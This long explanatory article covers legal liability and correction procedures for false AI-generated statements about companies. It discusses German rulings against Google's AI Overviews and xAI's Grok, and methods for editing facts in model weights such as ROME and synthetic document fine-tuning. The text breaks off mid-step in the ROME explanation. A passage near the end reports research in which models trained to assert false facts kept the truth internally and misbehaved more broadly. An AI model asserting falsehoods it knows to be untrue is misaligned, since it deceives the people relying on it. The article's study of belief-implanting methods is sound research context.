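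The special rule for search engines rests on the arguments that a search company cannot realistically check every page it finds and that people could not use the web without search engines. The Munich court found that neither argument applies to AI Overviews. Google can compare an overview with its source pages without contacting anyone, and ordinary links already help people navigate the web. Google said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

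Google also relied on a 2013 ruling about autocomplete, under which a search company generally becomes responsible for a harmful suggestion only after learning of it. The court replied that a suggestion helps a user ask a question, whereas an overview answers it.

Google also argued that the links beside the text show readers that the overview is based on other people's pages, and that users know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that readers could check the links, but held that this does not normally excuse a false statement. German courts already apply the same reasoning to newspaper headlines, because some people read only the front page. The overviews made sense on their own and contained no hint that they might be unreliable, so Google might argue in a later case that it now shows a clearer warning. But the court also observed that the feature would be much less useful if everyone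 had to check every link, which suggests that a general warning would not be enough.

The court was concerned that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, as Google argued, nobody would have to correct a false statement that took some investigation to disprove. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the claim. Under the same rule, nobody would have to correct the false statement about the Alder Hotel.

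The court said that one might consider requiring Google to check an overview only after someone complains. It did not need to decide this, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form, and Google had still not compared the overviews with their sources. Google could therefore argue in another case that it is not liable for a false answer nobody has reported.

### Proving that the claims were false

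In interim proceedings, a party only has to make its factual claims credible, and a sworn statement can be enough. The publishers submitted one stating that they had no connection with the other firms. Google offered no specific evidence against it, so the court treated the alleged connection as untrue.

German law puts the burden of proof on the speaker when a factual claim seriously damages a reputation. Google therefore had to show that the publishers had demanded money from customers who had already paid, or had withheld digital content. It pointed to negative reviews and forum posts about undelivered subscriptions and unfriendly customer service. The court held that reviews by unknown users do not establish that their content is true, and noted that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked the reviews. The ruling matters to ordinary businesses because most have some bad reviews.

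The court classed some of the claims as opinions, including the claim that the publishers were known for dubious practices. German law strongly protects opinions, even unreasonable ones, but this one was based mainly on the false connection with the other firms. The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had generated the text, so no person at Google was expressing a conviction. An AI company may therefore gain little legal protection by phrasing a false accusation as an opinion, although an unfavourable opinion based on true facts would be much harder to ban.

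The court refused two of the publishers' requests, both to ban the claim that they worked with a particular debt-collection company. Working with a debt collector is not especially damaging, so the publishers had to show that the claim was false, and their sworn statement did not mention the claim.

The publishers had also asked the court to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way and collected debts. The court said that this claim appeared in neither overview and that readers might at most infer it. However, the screenshot of the 20 January answer reproduced in LG München I ends by warning of a "known scheme" that does both. The court may have distinguished between a claim about the scheme and one about the publishers, but it did not explain this. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs and each publisher 10%.

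### What the order forbids

Google may not assert or spread the claims that the parent company:

- commits fraud or uses dubious business practices, is known for this, or shows signs of it
- is connected with the unrelated firms
- lures customers into "subscription traps", meaning paid subscriptions they enter unknowingly
- relies on phone calls that never took place, or unexpectedly bills for services after such calls
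- keeps demanding payment from customers who have already paid
- often changes its names and web addresses, or uses several names, to make it harder to identify
- does not unlock digital content that customers have paid for
- cannot be reached by phone and ignores written enquiries.

The subsidiary's list is almost the same, but leaves out the claim about phone calls, which concerned only the parent.

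The order ties each ban to screenshots of the overviews that Google displayed, using the words "as shown below". Google objected that the requests were too vague because they did not specify search terms. The court answered that the screenshots made the statements clear enough without them. Google could therefore breach the order by displaying a banned claim in response to a different search.

The judgment does not specify how closely a new wording must match the banned text to be covered. German courts generally extend an injunction to statements with the same essential content, so Google could not avoid the injunction by replacing "subscription traps" with "hidden subscriptions". A new allegation, such as tax evasion by the publishers, would need a new order. It is harder to tell whether the order would cover an overview saying that "some customers have had trouble cancelling", which resembles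 part of the banned text but could also be a fair summary of real reviews. It is also unclear whether the order would cover the same claim in Google's Gemini chatbot, since the screenshots show only AI Overviews.

Google had asked the court to limit any ban to Germany. The court refused, relying on EU rules under which other member states recognise its decisions.

The court can fine Google up to €250,000 for each breach, and the state receives the money. It can also order members of Google's management to be detained for up to six months, or two years in total. Under general German enforcement law, the court can impose a penalty only if the publishers apply for one and Google was at fault, at least through negligence. The publishers therefore have to keep checking what Google's AI writes about them, and Google has a reason to keep records of its attempts to comply.

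The court did not tell Google how to comply. Google could correct the confusion between the firms or stop showing AI Overviews for searches that include the publishers' names. The court also did not order Google to inform people who had seen the false answers, and the publishers had not asked for this.

### Google's argument that the text had already changed

By the time of the hearing, searches for the publisher's name with "scam" were producing different overviews. Some included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business mentioned in similar contexts. Such a warning is close to the best correction a company could hope for, because it gives the facts to readers who may have heard the false claim elsewhere.

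Google said that a revision through machine learning had caused the change and that users could no longer access the original text. It argued that there was therefore no longer any risk of repetition and no urgent need for an injunction.

The court accepted that Google was not showing the original overviews at that time. But even by Google's own account, nobody could rule out that the algorithms would produce the same claims again. Google had also not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if it repeated them, although the publishers' lawyers had asked for one on 2 February. In German law, such an undertaking is the usual way to remove the risk of repetition after a first violation.

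This seems the right approach, because an AI system can make the same claim again after one answer disappears. The publishers had already seen this happen. The answers of 20 and 26 January differed in wording and detail but accused them of much the same conduct.

### The appeal

Google was set to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 15 June 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* listed the injunction as in force in July, and public reports show no appeal decision yet. An appeal does not by itself suspend an interim injunction of this kind.

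German procedure does not allow a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, in interim cases. Munich's higher regional court would therefore make the final decision on this injunction, and the Federal Court of Justice could consider the issue only if the publishers or another company brought a full lawsuit.

### Other German rulings

On 29 February 2024, before the Munich ruling, a court in Kiel held a business-information portal directly liable for falsely reporting that a company had no assets. The portal's software had automatically extracted and processed information from mandatory public notices, according to the law firm newsletter *Legal monitoring Q4/2024*. The operator said that it had not been involved in this process. The court replied that the operator had chosen to use the software, which was incorrectly programmed, and had taken responsibility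 for the content.

The Hamburg case concerned a single post on X. On 6 August 2025 the account of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answered a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a political campaigning association, and attributed a high share of its income to federal funds. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

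On 23 September the court issued an interim injunction without a hearing (LG Hamburg, 2025). xAI had the burden of showing that the claim was true, but submitted nothing when given the opportunity to respond. The court held that xAI had made the statement its own by presenting it on the Grok account. It also rejected the idea that users would not take an AI's posts as fact, since Grok described its statements as based on facts.

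The maximum fine is the same as in Munich, but compliance is easier to check. The post had a fixed web address and was still online when the court ruled, so anyone could see whether xAI had removed it. Preventing Grok from making the claim again is harder. heise online's *LG Hamburg*, a news report, states that xAI must now ensure its AI no longer claims that taxpayers fund Campact, but the order refers to the statement "as it occurred" in that post. A new post with the same essential claim would probably breach the order, but a private answer in the Grok app might lead to a dispute about whether the order covers it.

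A Frankfurt court refused to grant an injunction against Google on 10 September 2025. A doctors' group had complained that an AI Overview about penis enlargement falsely described the operation as severing a hidden part of the penis and moving it outwards. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*, the court read the whole answer in context and found it "ultimately not false". A company that objects to a single sentence should therefore expect a court to consider the rest of the answer too.

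The Frankfurt case also had a different legal basis, because the overview made no accusation against the doctors. They relied on competition law and the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on very large online platforms. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, they argued that the answer hurt their business by reducing clicks to their websites. Given Google's dominance in search, the judges considered it entirely possible for a false overview to unlawfully obstruct other businesses. This reasoning could help a company when an AI answer misdescribes its kind of product without naming the company.

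A Berlin court appears to have disagreed with the Munich court about what an AI Overview is. PulseAugur's *Berlin court*, a short summary on a news aggregator, reports that the judges classed overviews as a new format for search results and found that Google lacks decisive control over their content. A perfume company had complained that Google displayed its brand beside cheaper alternatives. This is a much weaker complaint than one about a false accusation of fraud, so the two outcomes are compatible. However, the Berlin court's view of Google's control contradicts an important part of the Munich court's reasoning, and neither ruling binds the other court.

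The Federal Court of Justice may soon consider a related case. In May 2026 the higher regional court in Hamm ruled on a chatbot that had given false information on a medical practice's website. The law firm HÄRTING's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the chatbot's statements as the operator's own conduct under unfair competition law. The ruling was not final in June, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Because the chatbot was promoting its operator's own services, a decision by the Federal Court of Justice would not directly settle who is responsible for false claims about another company, but it could show whether the court accepts that automated text can be a company's own statement.

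### Why companies cannot use data-protection rights

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and, in certain circumstances, erased. The Munich court held that the publishers could not use this right because they are not human beings. It found no substitute in the EU's AI Act, which at most allows a complaint to a regulator and leaves existing legal remedies unchanged.

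The publishers relied instead on a company's right of personality. German courts derive this right from the constitution, which extends basic rights to organisations where the nature of the right allows. The right of personality protects a company's standing as a business or employer, and the company enforces it through the Civil Code. Another provision of the Code covers false factual claims that endanger a business's credit.

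In LG Bielefeld (2025), which does not appear to involve AI, a company and a man obtained an interim injunction against the same opponent. The court based the company's claim on personality rights and the man's on the GDPR's right to erasure. Similarly, if an AI system accused both the Alder Hotel and its owner of fraud, only the owner could use the GDPR, and only for the part about him.

The difference matters most for information that an AI system stores but does not show to anyone. Personality rights let a company act against a damaging statement made to others. The GDPR also covers data that an organisation merely holds, and it can require the organisation to tell recipients about a correction. If a booking agent reads its own note about the Alder Hotel and reserves a room elsewhere, it may never make a statement to anyone. The hotel might then have no clear claim under German law to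 have the note corrected, even if it learned that the note existed.

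## Deciding whether a company's complaint is right

A company usually writes to the operator of an AI system before it sues. The operator then has to decide whether what the system said about the company is false, often after hearing only from the company. Some complaints are about true accusations, and treating those as false can harm the company's customers.

### What a usable notice contains

A notice is a message telling the operator of an AI system that a particular statement is false. The person who reads it has probably never heard of the company, and may get a different answer when repeating the search. The Alder Hotel's notice might look like this:

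| Part | What the hotel would write |
|---|---|
| System | Google AI Overview, on a phone, signed out |
| Query | "is the alder hotel accessible" |
| Date | 3 November 2026, 14:20 |
| Exact output | The full text and a screenshot, including the links |
| False element | "Disabled guests have sued the hotel." The hotel does not dispute the rest |
| Identity | Registered name, address and company number, and a statement that it has no connection with the Alder House Hotel |
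| Evidence | The newspaper story, which names Alder House; a search of court records; a signed statement from the owner |

An operator may not know which names belong to a company, so the company's notice should explain this. In the Munich case, Google argued that the notice should have explained why the parent company and its subsidiary were affected, because its overview never named the parent and mentioned the subsidiary only in brackets. LG München I rejected this argument because the first overview made both recognisable. A sentence in the notice explaining who owned the online shop might have prevented the objection.

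The evidence also has to cover each false element separately, as the publishers' failure over the debt-collection claim showed.

### What the reporting channels ask for

Google's *Report Content for Legal Reasons* tells complainants to choose the product and the legal reason, give the specific web address, and explain what is unlawful and why. Google confirms receipt by email with a reference number. A company that finds the same false claim in two Google products must submit a separate notice for each.

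A web address is a poor way to identify an AI Overview, because the address of a results page records the search terms, and someone who opens it later may see a harmless answer. In June 2024, Google's *Report a legal removal issue* form for YouTube's AI features instead had a question about which feature the complaint concerned, such as video summaries or the conversational tool. The answer at least directs the complaint to the right system.

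On OpenAI's *Report Content* form, the sender must provide web addresses "where available", a detailed explanation and, if possible, the specific law, and attest that the report is truthful and complete. A ChatGPT user can also report an answer within the conversation by tapping thumbs-down and choosing "Safety or Legal concern". The hotel's owner can't do this if the false answer appeared in a customer's conversation, but the customer could create a shared link to the conversation for the owner to report.

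According to an OpenAI help page, its staff may review reported websites and apply filters to help keep ChatGPT from relying on unreliable ones. This could help if a blog had invented a story about the Alder Hotel. But filtering out the newspaper that accurately reported on Alder House would penalise a reliable source for the model's mistake.

Sending a form does not guarantee a useful reply. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. In September 2025, its researchers used OpenAI's form for EU users to report 20 ChatGPT answers about self-harm and eating disorders. After two weeks they had received one reply, which did not identify the report it answered. The test is more than a year old and did not involve defamation, but a company would have the same difficulty proving that OpenAI had considered a particular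 claim.

### Checking a fabricated allegation

Fabricated allegations are the easiest to check when the answer cites sources. The operator can open the cited pages and see whether they make the claim about a company with the same full name and location. In the Alder Hotel case, a reviewer could see within minutes that the newspaper story names a different hotel in another town. The Munich court expected Google to make this kind of comparison. Software could do much of the checking, as it did for Xu and colleagues.

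The comparison shows only that the cited pages don't support the claim. Somebody may have sued the Alder Hotel without those pages reporting it. But an operator with no source for an accusation has little reason to keep publishing it, and can restore it if a source turns up.

Checking a complaint is harder when a model answers from its weights and cites no source. The operator can search for a source and examine the company's evidence. If the allegation is about a lawsuit, searching court records helps but may not settle the question, because many courts keep separate records and other businesses may have similar names.

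If a model confuses two companies with the same name, the operator should correct the model's answer, not the newspaper's story. Lecture notes from Universität Greifswald cite a 1957 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that supports this distinction. In that case, a report of insolvency proceedings clearly referred to a particular company, so it was not untrue merely because a solvent retailer had the same name.

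### Checking a repeated allegation

Suppose instead that a travel blogger writes that the Alder Hotel turned away a guest in a wheelchair, and an AI answer accurately summarises the post. The hotel says this never happened. Comparing the answer with the post would not show whether the hotel is right, because the post does make the claim.

The hotel may have booking records, emails and the names of staff on duty, and the blogger may have a message from the guest. An AI company has none of this evidence, and its reviewers can't question witnesses. But they can ask both sides for it, and check whether other sources reported the incident independently or copied the blog.

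German press law offers a model for publishing an accusation before anyone has established whether it is true. Müller-Franken's *Die Beweislast bei der Verdachtsberichterstattung* sets out the conditions that courts have developed. The press must have a minimum of supporting evidence, and the matter must be serious and of legitimate public interest. The press must also research the claim carefully, normally ask the person concerned for comment, and avoid presenting that person as guilty.

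An AI answer will rarely meet these conditions by itself, because the system doesn't contact the hotel before answering, but the answer could rely on a newspaper that did. A carefully researched article that includes the hotel's denial should therefore count for more than an anonymous post. If the AI answer leaves out the denial, the operator should restore it.

### Describing a pending or settled case

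In another variant, a guest has sued the Alder Hotel, and an AI answer states that the hotel discriminates against disabled people. The hotel asks the operator to remove every mention of the case. The answer is wrong because it presents an allegation as a finding, but removing the lawsuit would hide a fact that some customers would want to know. The operator should correct the answer so that it describes the case accurately.

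| Stage of the case | Accurate wording |
|---|---|
| No ruling yet | "In March 2026 a guest sued the Alder Hotel, alleging discrimination. The hotel denies this, and the court has not ruled." |
| Settled | "The guest and the hotel settled the case in August 2026. No court decided whether the hotel had discriminated." |
| Dismissed | "A court dismissed the guest's lawsuit in August 2026." |
| Lost, with an appeal pending | "A court found in August 2026 that the hotel had discriminated. The hotel has appealed." |

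*Anspruch auf Unterlassung unzulässiger Verdachtsberichterstattungen* (2023), a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH), likewise forbids prejudging someone in a report that identifies them as a suspect.

Accurate wording also goes out of date. If a court dismisses a lawsuit in August, an answer that still calls it pending in December misleads customers. The operator needs to record the court and case number so that it can check the case's status again.

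### Who has to prove what

For many complaints, neither side can prove its case. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof, and American and German law often assign it differently.

The leading American case also involved a business. Between 1975 and 1976, The Philadelphia Inquirer published articles linking a chain of drinks and snack stores to organised crime. Pennsylvania law presumed that damaging statements were false and required the newspaper to prove them true. In *Philadelphia Newspapers, Inc. v. Hepps* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this rule by five votes to four. It held that even a private plaintiff seeking damages from a newspaper over a statement of public concern must prove that the statement is false.

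The majority accepted that its rule would sometimes leave victims of false statements without compensation. When the evidence is unclear, nobody can tell those cases from ones in which the statement was true. The majority chose to protect true speech, which the opposite rule would sometimes punish.

In Germany, whoever makes a damaging factual claim generally has to prove it, as Google had to in Munich. Müller-Franken explains that if the press can show it met the conditions for reporting a suspicion, the person concerned has to prove the claim false. Speakers outside the press can also rely on a legitimate interest in publishing, so an AI company could try to use this exception, but it would have to show comparable care.

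Suppose an operator receives 100 complaints, each about a repeated allegation that no evidence can settle, and 70 of the allegations are false. If companies must prove falsity, the operator keeps all 100 statements, including 70 false ones. If the operator must prove truth, it removes all 100, including 30 true ones. A real operator wouldn't know these numbers, so it couldn't choose the better rule by counting the mistakes each would cause.

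The burden of proof matters less for some claims than for others. Court records may settle whether anyone has sued the Alder Hotel, whichever side has to produce them. It is much harder to prove that no employee has ever turned away a disabled guest.

Under German law, according to Müller-Franken, a court can forbid someone to repeat a damaging claim that nobody has proved, but will not force them to retract it, because it might be true. An AI operator could similarly stop stating an unproved accusation without announcing that it is false. A retraction record (a machine-readable statement that a claim is withdrawn) should give the actual reason.

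### The risk of removing true criticism

Companies have strong reasons to complain about accurate accusations as well as false ones. A hotel that did turn away disabled guests would lose fewer bookings if AI systems stopped mentioning the refusals. If operators accept complaints too easily, they will hide information that customers need.

Google Maps shows how large this problem could become. In 2025, Google removed about 1.6 million reviews in Germany after defamation complaints, against about 450 in the rest of the EU, according to Berlin consumer-centre figures reported in *How a Google Maps update exposes altered business ratings in Germany* (Krantz, 2026). The difference must come mainly from German law and how businesses use it, since German reviewers are surely not thousands of times more likely to lie.

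According to Google's *Appealing a removed review in Germany*, most requests to remove a review state only that the reviewer was not a customer. A business can claim that it has no record of the transaction, and German courts generally order removal unless there is evidence to the contrary. Google tells reviewers that a removal does not necessarily mean the business has proved anything.

The reviewer then has to find a receipt or a booking confirmation for a meal eaten months ago. Krantz reports that Google removes the review temporarily while it contacts the reviewer, who has limited time to appeal. PPC Land cites a former Google review moderator who said that Google removes the review only if the reviewer fails to respond in time. On either account, the business gets the review removed if the reviewer does not answer. Some of the 1.6 million reviews were undoubtedly fake, but the total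 can't show how many, because a genuine review is also removed if its author does not answer.

Platforms also have little reason to defend a disputed review. Google, for example, risks a lawsuit if it keeps one and loses almost nothing by deleting it. PPC Land reports that a Düsseldorf court ruled in January 2025 that a platform can be liable for failing to prevent certain violations, which encourages cautious moderation.

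AI answers could make this worse. On Google Maps, the reviewer hears about the complaint and can object. If an operator removes an accurate warning from an AI answer, the guest the hotel turned away probably never finds out. One complaint could also lead the operator to remove a sentence that summarised dozens of reviews.

### Protecting accurate criticism

These risks are a reason to require evidence and let other people challenge a decision, but they don't justify keeping a fabricated allegation, because removing it doesn't silence any critics.

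When a source supports the disputed claim, the operator should tell the source's publisher about the complaint and explain the decision to both sides. The travel blogger could then send the guest's message as evidence. A refusal should be specific enough that the company knows what to provide next. For example, the operator could tell the hotel, "Your court search covers 2025, but the article describes a lawsuit from 2023."

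Either side should be able to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. An appeal is only useful if people have time to gather evidence. Whoever decides should not treat a blogger's failure to answer one email as proof that a hotel's complaint is right.

Public logs can discourage excessive complaints. PPC Land reports that in April 2026 Google Maps began showing how many reviews it had removed from a German business's profile after defamation complaints. Google's *Defamation Removal Notices in Germany* explains that the notice gives a range, such as "11 to 20", covers the previous 365 days and leaves out removals that reviewers successfully appealed. A customer may be wary of a restaurant with excellent ratings and more than 250 removed reviews. The count is less fair to a business that received a wave of fake reviews, because its notice looks the same.

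Automattic's *EU Notices of Illegal Content*, another kind of log, gives an overview of the reports the web-hosting company has received since February 2024. A log for AI answers would have to avoid spreading false accusations. If it printed "Alder Hotel sued by disabled guests" beside the word "removed", a search system might retrieve the accusation and miss the label. It would be safer to publish totals and reasons and give researchers access to the individual cases.

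If nobody can settle whether an accusation is true, the operator could show the company's reply beside it: "A travel blogger wrote that the hotel turned away a guest in a wheelchair. The hotel denies this." German press laws give people and organisations a similar right of reply, usually without anyone first deciding who is right. Adding a reply takes little work and keeps the criticism visible. But some customers will still avoid the hotel, and a booking agent might treat any dispute as a reason to choose another. If the model made up the allegation, a reply is the wrong remedy, because it would present the model's mistake as one side of a real dispute.

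Penalties could deter some companies from filing false complaints. American copyright law, for instance, allows people to claim damages from someone who knowingly misrepresents material as infringing in a removal notice. Operators could refuse further complaints from companies that repeatedly submit invented evidence. They should not penalise a company merely because its complaint is rejected, or small businesses may be afraid to report real errors.

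### The EU's complaint rules

The Digital Services Act already requires several of these protections for content that users post. Under Article 16, a hosting service must let anyone report illegal content electronically. The report should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, confirm that the sender is acting in good faith and usually identify the sender. The service must decide without undue delay and tell the sender how to challenge the decision. If the service removes a post, Article 17 requires it to give the user who posted it a statement of reasons.

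Online platforms, apart from most small ones, must also offer both sides a free internal complaint process, and either side can take the dispute to a certified outside body. After a warning, these platforms must temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send obviously unfounded ones.

These rules work imperfectly even for users' posts. Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025 about possible violations of the Act (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Most were about platforms that gave inadequate reasons for their decisions or had reporting systems that were hard to use.

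The rules fit AI answers even less well, because they assume someone other than the operator supplied the content. If a guest posts a false story about the Alder Hotel on a travel forum, the forum can hear from both the guest and the hotel. But if the operator's own model writes the story, there is no author to receive the reasons or defend the claim, and the operator is judging a complaint about its own statement. OpenAI's form promises to notify the "content owner" if it takes action, but it is unclear who that would be for an answer written by ChatGPT. Deleting the answer also wouldn't stop the model from repeating the claim to someone else.

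It is also disputed whether a search engine counts as a hosting service. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page offers an Article 16 form, but the Munich court denied Google the protection given to hosts because the overviews were Google's own statements. An operator might use the same reasoning to argue that it does not owe companies a host's complaint procedure for such statements. A company could then have a stronger claim in court but a weaker right to a reasoned decision beforehand.

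The EU has since placed ChatGPT under stricter supervision by designating it a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reports about 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to 30 September.

The additional duties apply from January 2027. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* lists risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. These duties concern risks across the whole service and don't require OpenAI to resolve an individual company's complaint in a particular way.

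It is unclear how far the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers answers that ChatGPT writes without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. They also note that approved researchers will be able to request data on systemic risks and on whether OpenAI's measures against them are adequate. If false accusations against companies qualify as such a risk, researchers could examine how often OpenAI acts on notices and how often the accusations reappear.

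## Correcting a claim in a model's weights

An operator that accepts a company's complaint may want to change the model itself, so that every product using it stops making the false claim. The model's developer can retrain it without the source of the claim, train it further on corrections, edit selected weights, or train it to forget the claim, which is called unlearning. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on facts about capitals, employers and relatives, so the results are only a rough guide to how well the methods would correct a false claim about a lawsuit.

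### Why a claim has no single address

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the part of GPT-2 XL, an early language model, that recalls facts such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle. They gave the model 1,000 factual statements to complete, then added random noise to each subject's name. The noise cut the probability of the original answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Then they kept the noise but restored the model's original computation in one place at a time. Restoring a single place in the middle layers (the middle stages of computation), at the last word fragment of the name, recovered 8.7 of those percentage points.

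The experiment shows roughly where the model retrieves a fact, but it doesn't identify a single weight or layer that stores it. Meng and colleagues suspect that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. They also note that a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, so changing "the Space Needle is Seattle's landmark" doesn't change "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle." A developer could therefore correct the answer to "Who sued Wolf River Electric?" and still get the wrong answer to "Which solar companies did Minnesota's Attorney General sue?"

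A fabricated allegation may be even harder to find, because it may just be a tendency to associate one company with another's scandal. A model might have correctly learned that disabled guests sued Alder House, but attribute the lawsuit to the Alder Hotel when asked about the hotel. The developer has to weaken that tendency without damaging the correct association with Alder House. An allegation that many websites had copied before the model was trained is probably stored more like an ordinary fact.

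### Retraining without the source

Retraining means removing the pages that contain the allegation from the training text and building the model again. It should work best for a repeated allegation, if the developer finds the copies and paraphrases as well as the original page.

In the Alder Hotel's case, the only page to remove would be the accurate story about Alder House, and the new model might still output a guess when asked whether anyone has sued the Alder Hotel. Adding pages that clearly distinguish the two hotels would be more useful.

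Developers first train a model on a large collection of text and then post-train it to follow instructions and behave well. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* that after any change to that collection, a developer has to repeat all of post-training before it can measure the effect. A developer is unlikely to do this for one hotel. But a developer that is already building its next model could include a correction with little extra work if it has kept a list of the complaints it accepted. The existing model would continue to make the claim in the meantime.

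### Further training on corrections

A developer can also continue training an existing model on text that contains the correct information. In a common version of this, synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a fact as true, and the developer trains the existing model on them.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply such training changes a model. They used 24 false facts, from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each one, they trained the language model Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents and as many ordinary web pages. They compared this with stating the fact in the model's instructions and with AlphaEdit, a method that changes selected weights directly.

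The researchers then tested whether the models would keep to the new facts when challenged. They told each model that its training had included something false and asked what it really believed. They also had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Models trained on the documents mostly kept to the new fact, except when it was absurd. Models given it only in their instructions often abandoned it. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often changing one consequence of a fact without the others.

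This is fairly encouraging for companies. A true and plausible correction about an obscure hotel should be easier to teach a model than a false law of gravity, because few texts contradict the correction. But the same method could teach a model a false allegation.

The training can also damage other knowledge. Nutter and colleagues found that models trained in this way began to treat unrelated invented names as real. Qwen3-14B, for example, gave the fictional Tyrell Corporation a 3% chance of being real before it trained on documents about new behaviours, and a 53% chance afterwards. This could be a serious side effect of correcting claims about companies. According to Anthropic's research, a model may invent an answer when it wrongly treats a name as familiar, so a model that accepts too many names as real might make more false claims about small firms.

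Nutter and colleagues reduce the damage with a method called grafting. They train the version of the model from before post-training on the documents, then add the resulting change in weights to the finished model. With grafting, the Tyrell Corporation's score rose only to 18%. In a separate test with five false facts, grafting taught the facts a little less strongly than ordinary training (82 against 93 on a 100-point scale) but avoided 94% of the loss in general ability.

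Changing one fact in a model can also make it get other facts wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built a network of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia, linking facts that share a person, place or other subject. They trained four models on false replacements, such as Lyon as the capital of France. Each training set had 150 questions about the new fact and 500 others to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. The models still made new errors on facts they had previously got right, up to five links away from the changed fact.

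When the changed subject and a neighbouring one had very similar names, the models lost 63.5% of their previously correct answers about the neighbour, compared with about 35% for pairs with little similarity. The evidence is mixed on whether correcting a claim about one of the two Alder hotels would cause errors about the other. Fewer than 1% of the pairs had such similar names, and when Zhang and colleagues compared only neighbours of the same fact at the same distance, similarity had almost no correlation with errors. A true correction might also do less harm than these false replacements, because it does not conflict with the rest of what the model has learned.

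The models most often lost facts whose answers were well connected, meaning that many other facts had the same person or place as their answer. Changing such facts also tended to cause more errors in other facts. A correction involving Minnesota's Attorney General may therefore be riskier than one about a small hotel's owner. Zhang and colleagues reduced the losses by also training the model on a small set of well-connected facts during the update.

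### Does training on a denial teach the denial?

Training a model on the obvious correction, "Disabled guests never sued the Alder Hotel," also trains it to write "sued the Alder Hotel" after "disabled guests". The model may learn this association better than the word "never".

Models often handle negation badly, even in simple questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. The experiment only tested how models answer questions, so a model could still learn from a denial it reads in training.

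An informal experiment by gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, comes closer. gabeorosan trained a model on documents containing a false claim, with different warnings attached. The warning "The document below is false" had little effect. The model believed the claim much less when the warning attributed the document to a known fiction author or had a credible expert call it false. The test used only one claim, and after discussing this, gabeorosan agreed that the difference came largely from the phrasing and from the model learning to disbelieve that particular claim. It was hard to make general warnings work.

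This is weak evidence, but it suggests a risk for companies. A correction notice that is labeled "false" at the top and then reprints the whole allegation looks much like the documents in that test. If a developer later trains a model on the notice, the model may learn the allegation.

Editing a denial directly into the weights has not solved the problem either. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) used AlphaEdit to add negated facts to models. The edited models did slightly better on negated examples, but on one dataset they did worse on the original, positive versions.

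*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes fine-tuning models on false claims that fact-checkers have paired with corrections, so that the models learn to reject the claim or reply with the correction. This seems safer than training on a document that repeats the allegation at length, because the model learns how to respond when someone raises the claim. The paper also warns that too many such examples could teach the model to produce the falsehoods.

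None of these experiments trained a model on a true denial about a company, so they don't show whether such a denial would help or backfire. It is probably safer to write mostly affirmative statements: who owns the Alder Hotel, which town it is in, and that the hotel in the lawsuit was Alder House, a different business. The documents in Slocum and colleagues' experiment similarly described a world in which the new fact was true.

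It might also help if the correction came from a trustworthy source, such as a court. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), models absorbed new statements more readily when the statements carried a tag that had marked reliable information earlier in training. But Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent credibility of their synthetic documents made little difference.

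Training a model on a false correction may also affect how it behaves on other subjects. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), researchers trained models to assert false facts. All of the models did so, but some still represented the true fact internally, and those were the most likely to misbehave in other ways. If a hotel that had turned away disabled guests persuaded an AI company to train its model to deny it, the model could mislead customers and also become less trustworthy on other subjects. Developers therefore have their own reason to check complaints carefully before training on them.

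### How ROME edits a fact

Knowledge editing replaces one fact by changing selected weights, without the thousands of documents that further training needs. The best-known early method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022.

ROME treats part of a middle layer as a table that maps keys to values. A key, k, is a list of numbers that represents a subject, such as the Alder Hotel. A value, v, is the list of numbers that the layer produces for that key, which later layers use to produce facts about the subject. The table is a grid of weights, W, and multiplying it by a key gives the value: v = Wk. Every subject uses the same grid, so no row is reserved for one company.

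An edit has three steps:

1. **Find the subject's key, k\*.** The researchers place the subject's name after 50 short random texts, record the key at the last word fragment of the name each time, and take the average.
2. **Find the new value, v\*.** A search procedure looks for a value that makes the model give the desired answer. It also tries to keep the model's completion of "The Alder Hotel is a..." the same, so that the model still treats the subject as a hotel.
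3. **Change the weights** so that the key produces the new value:
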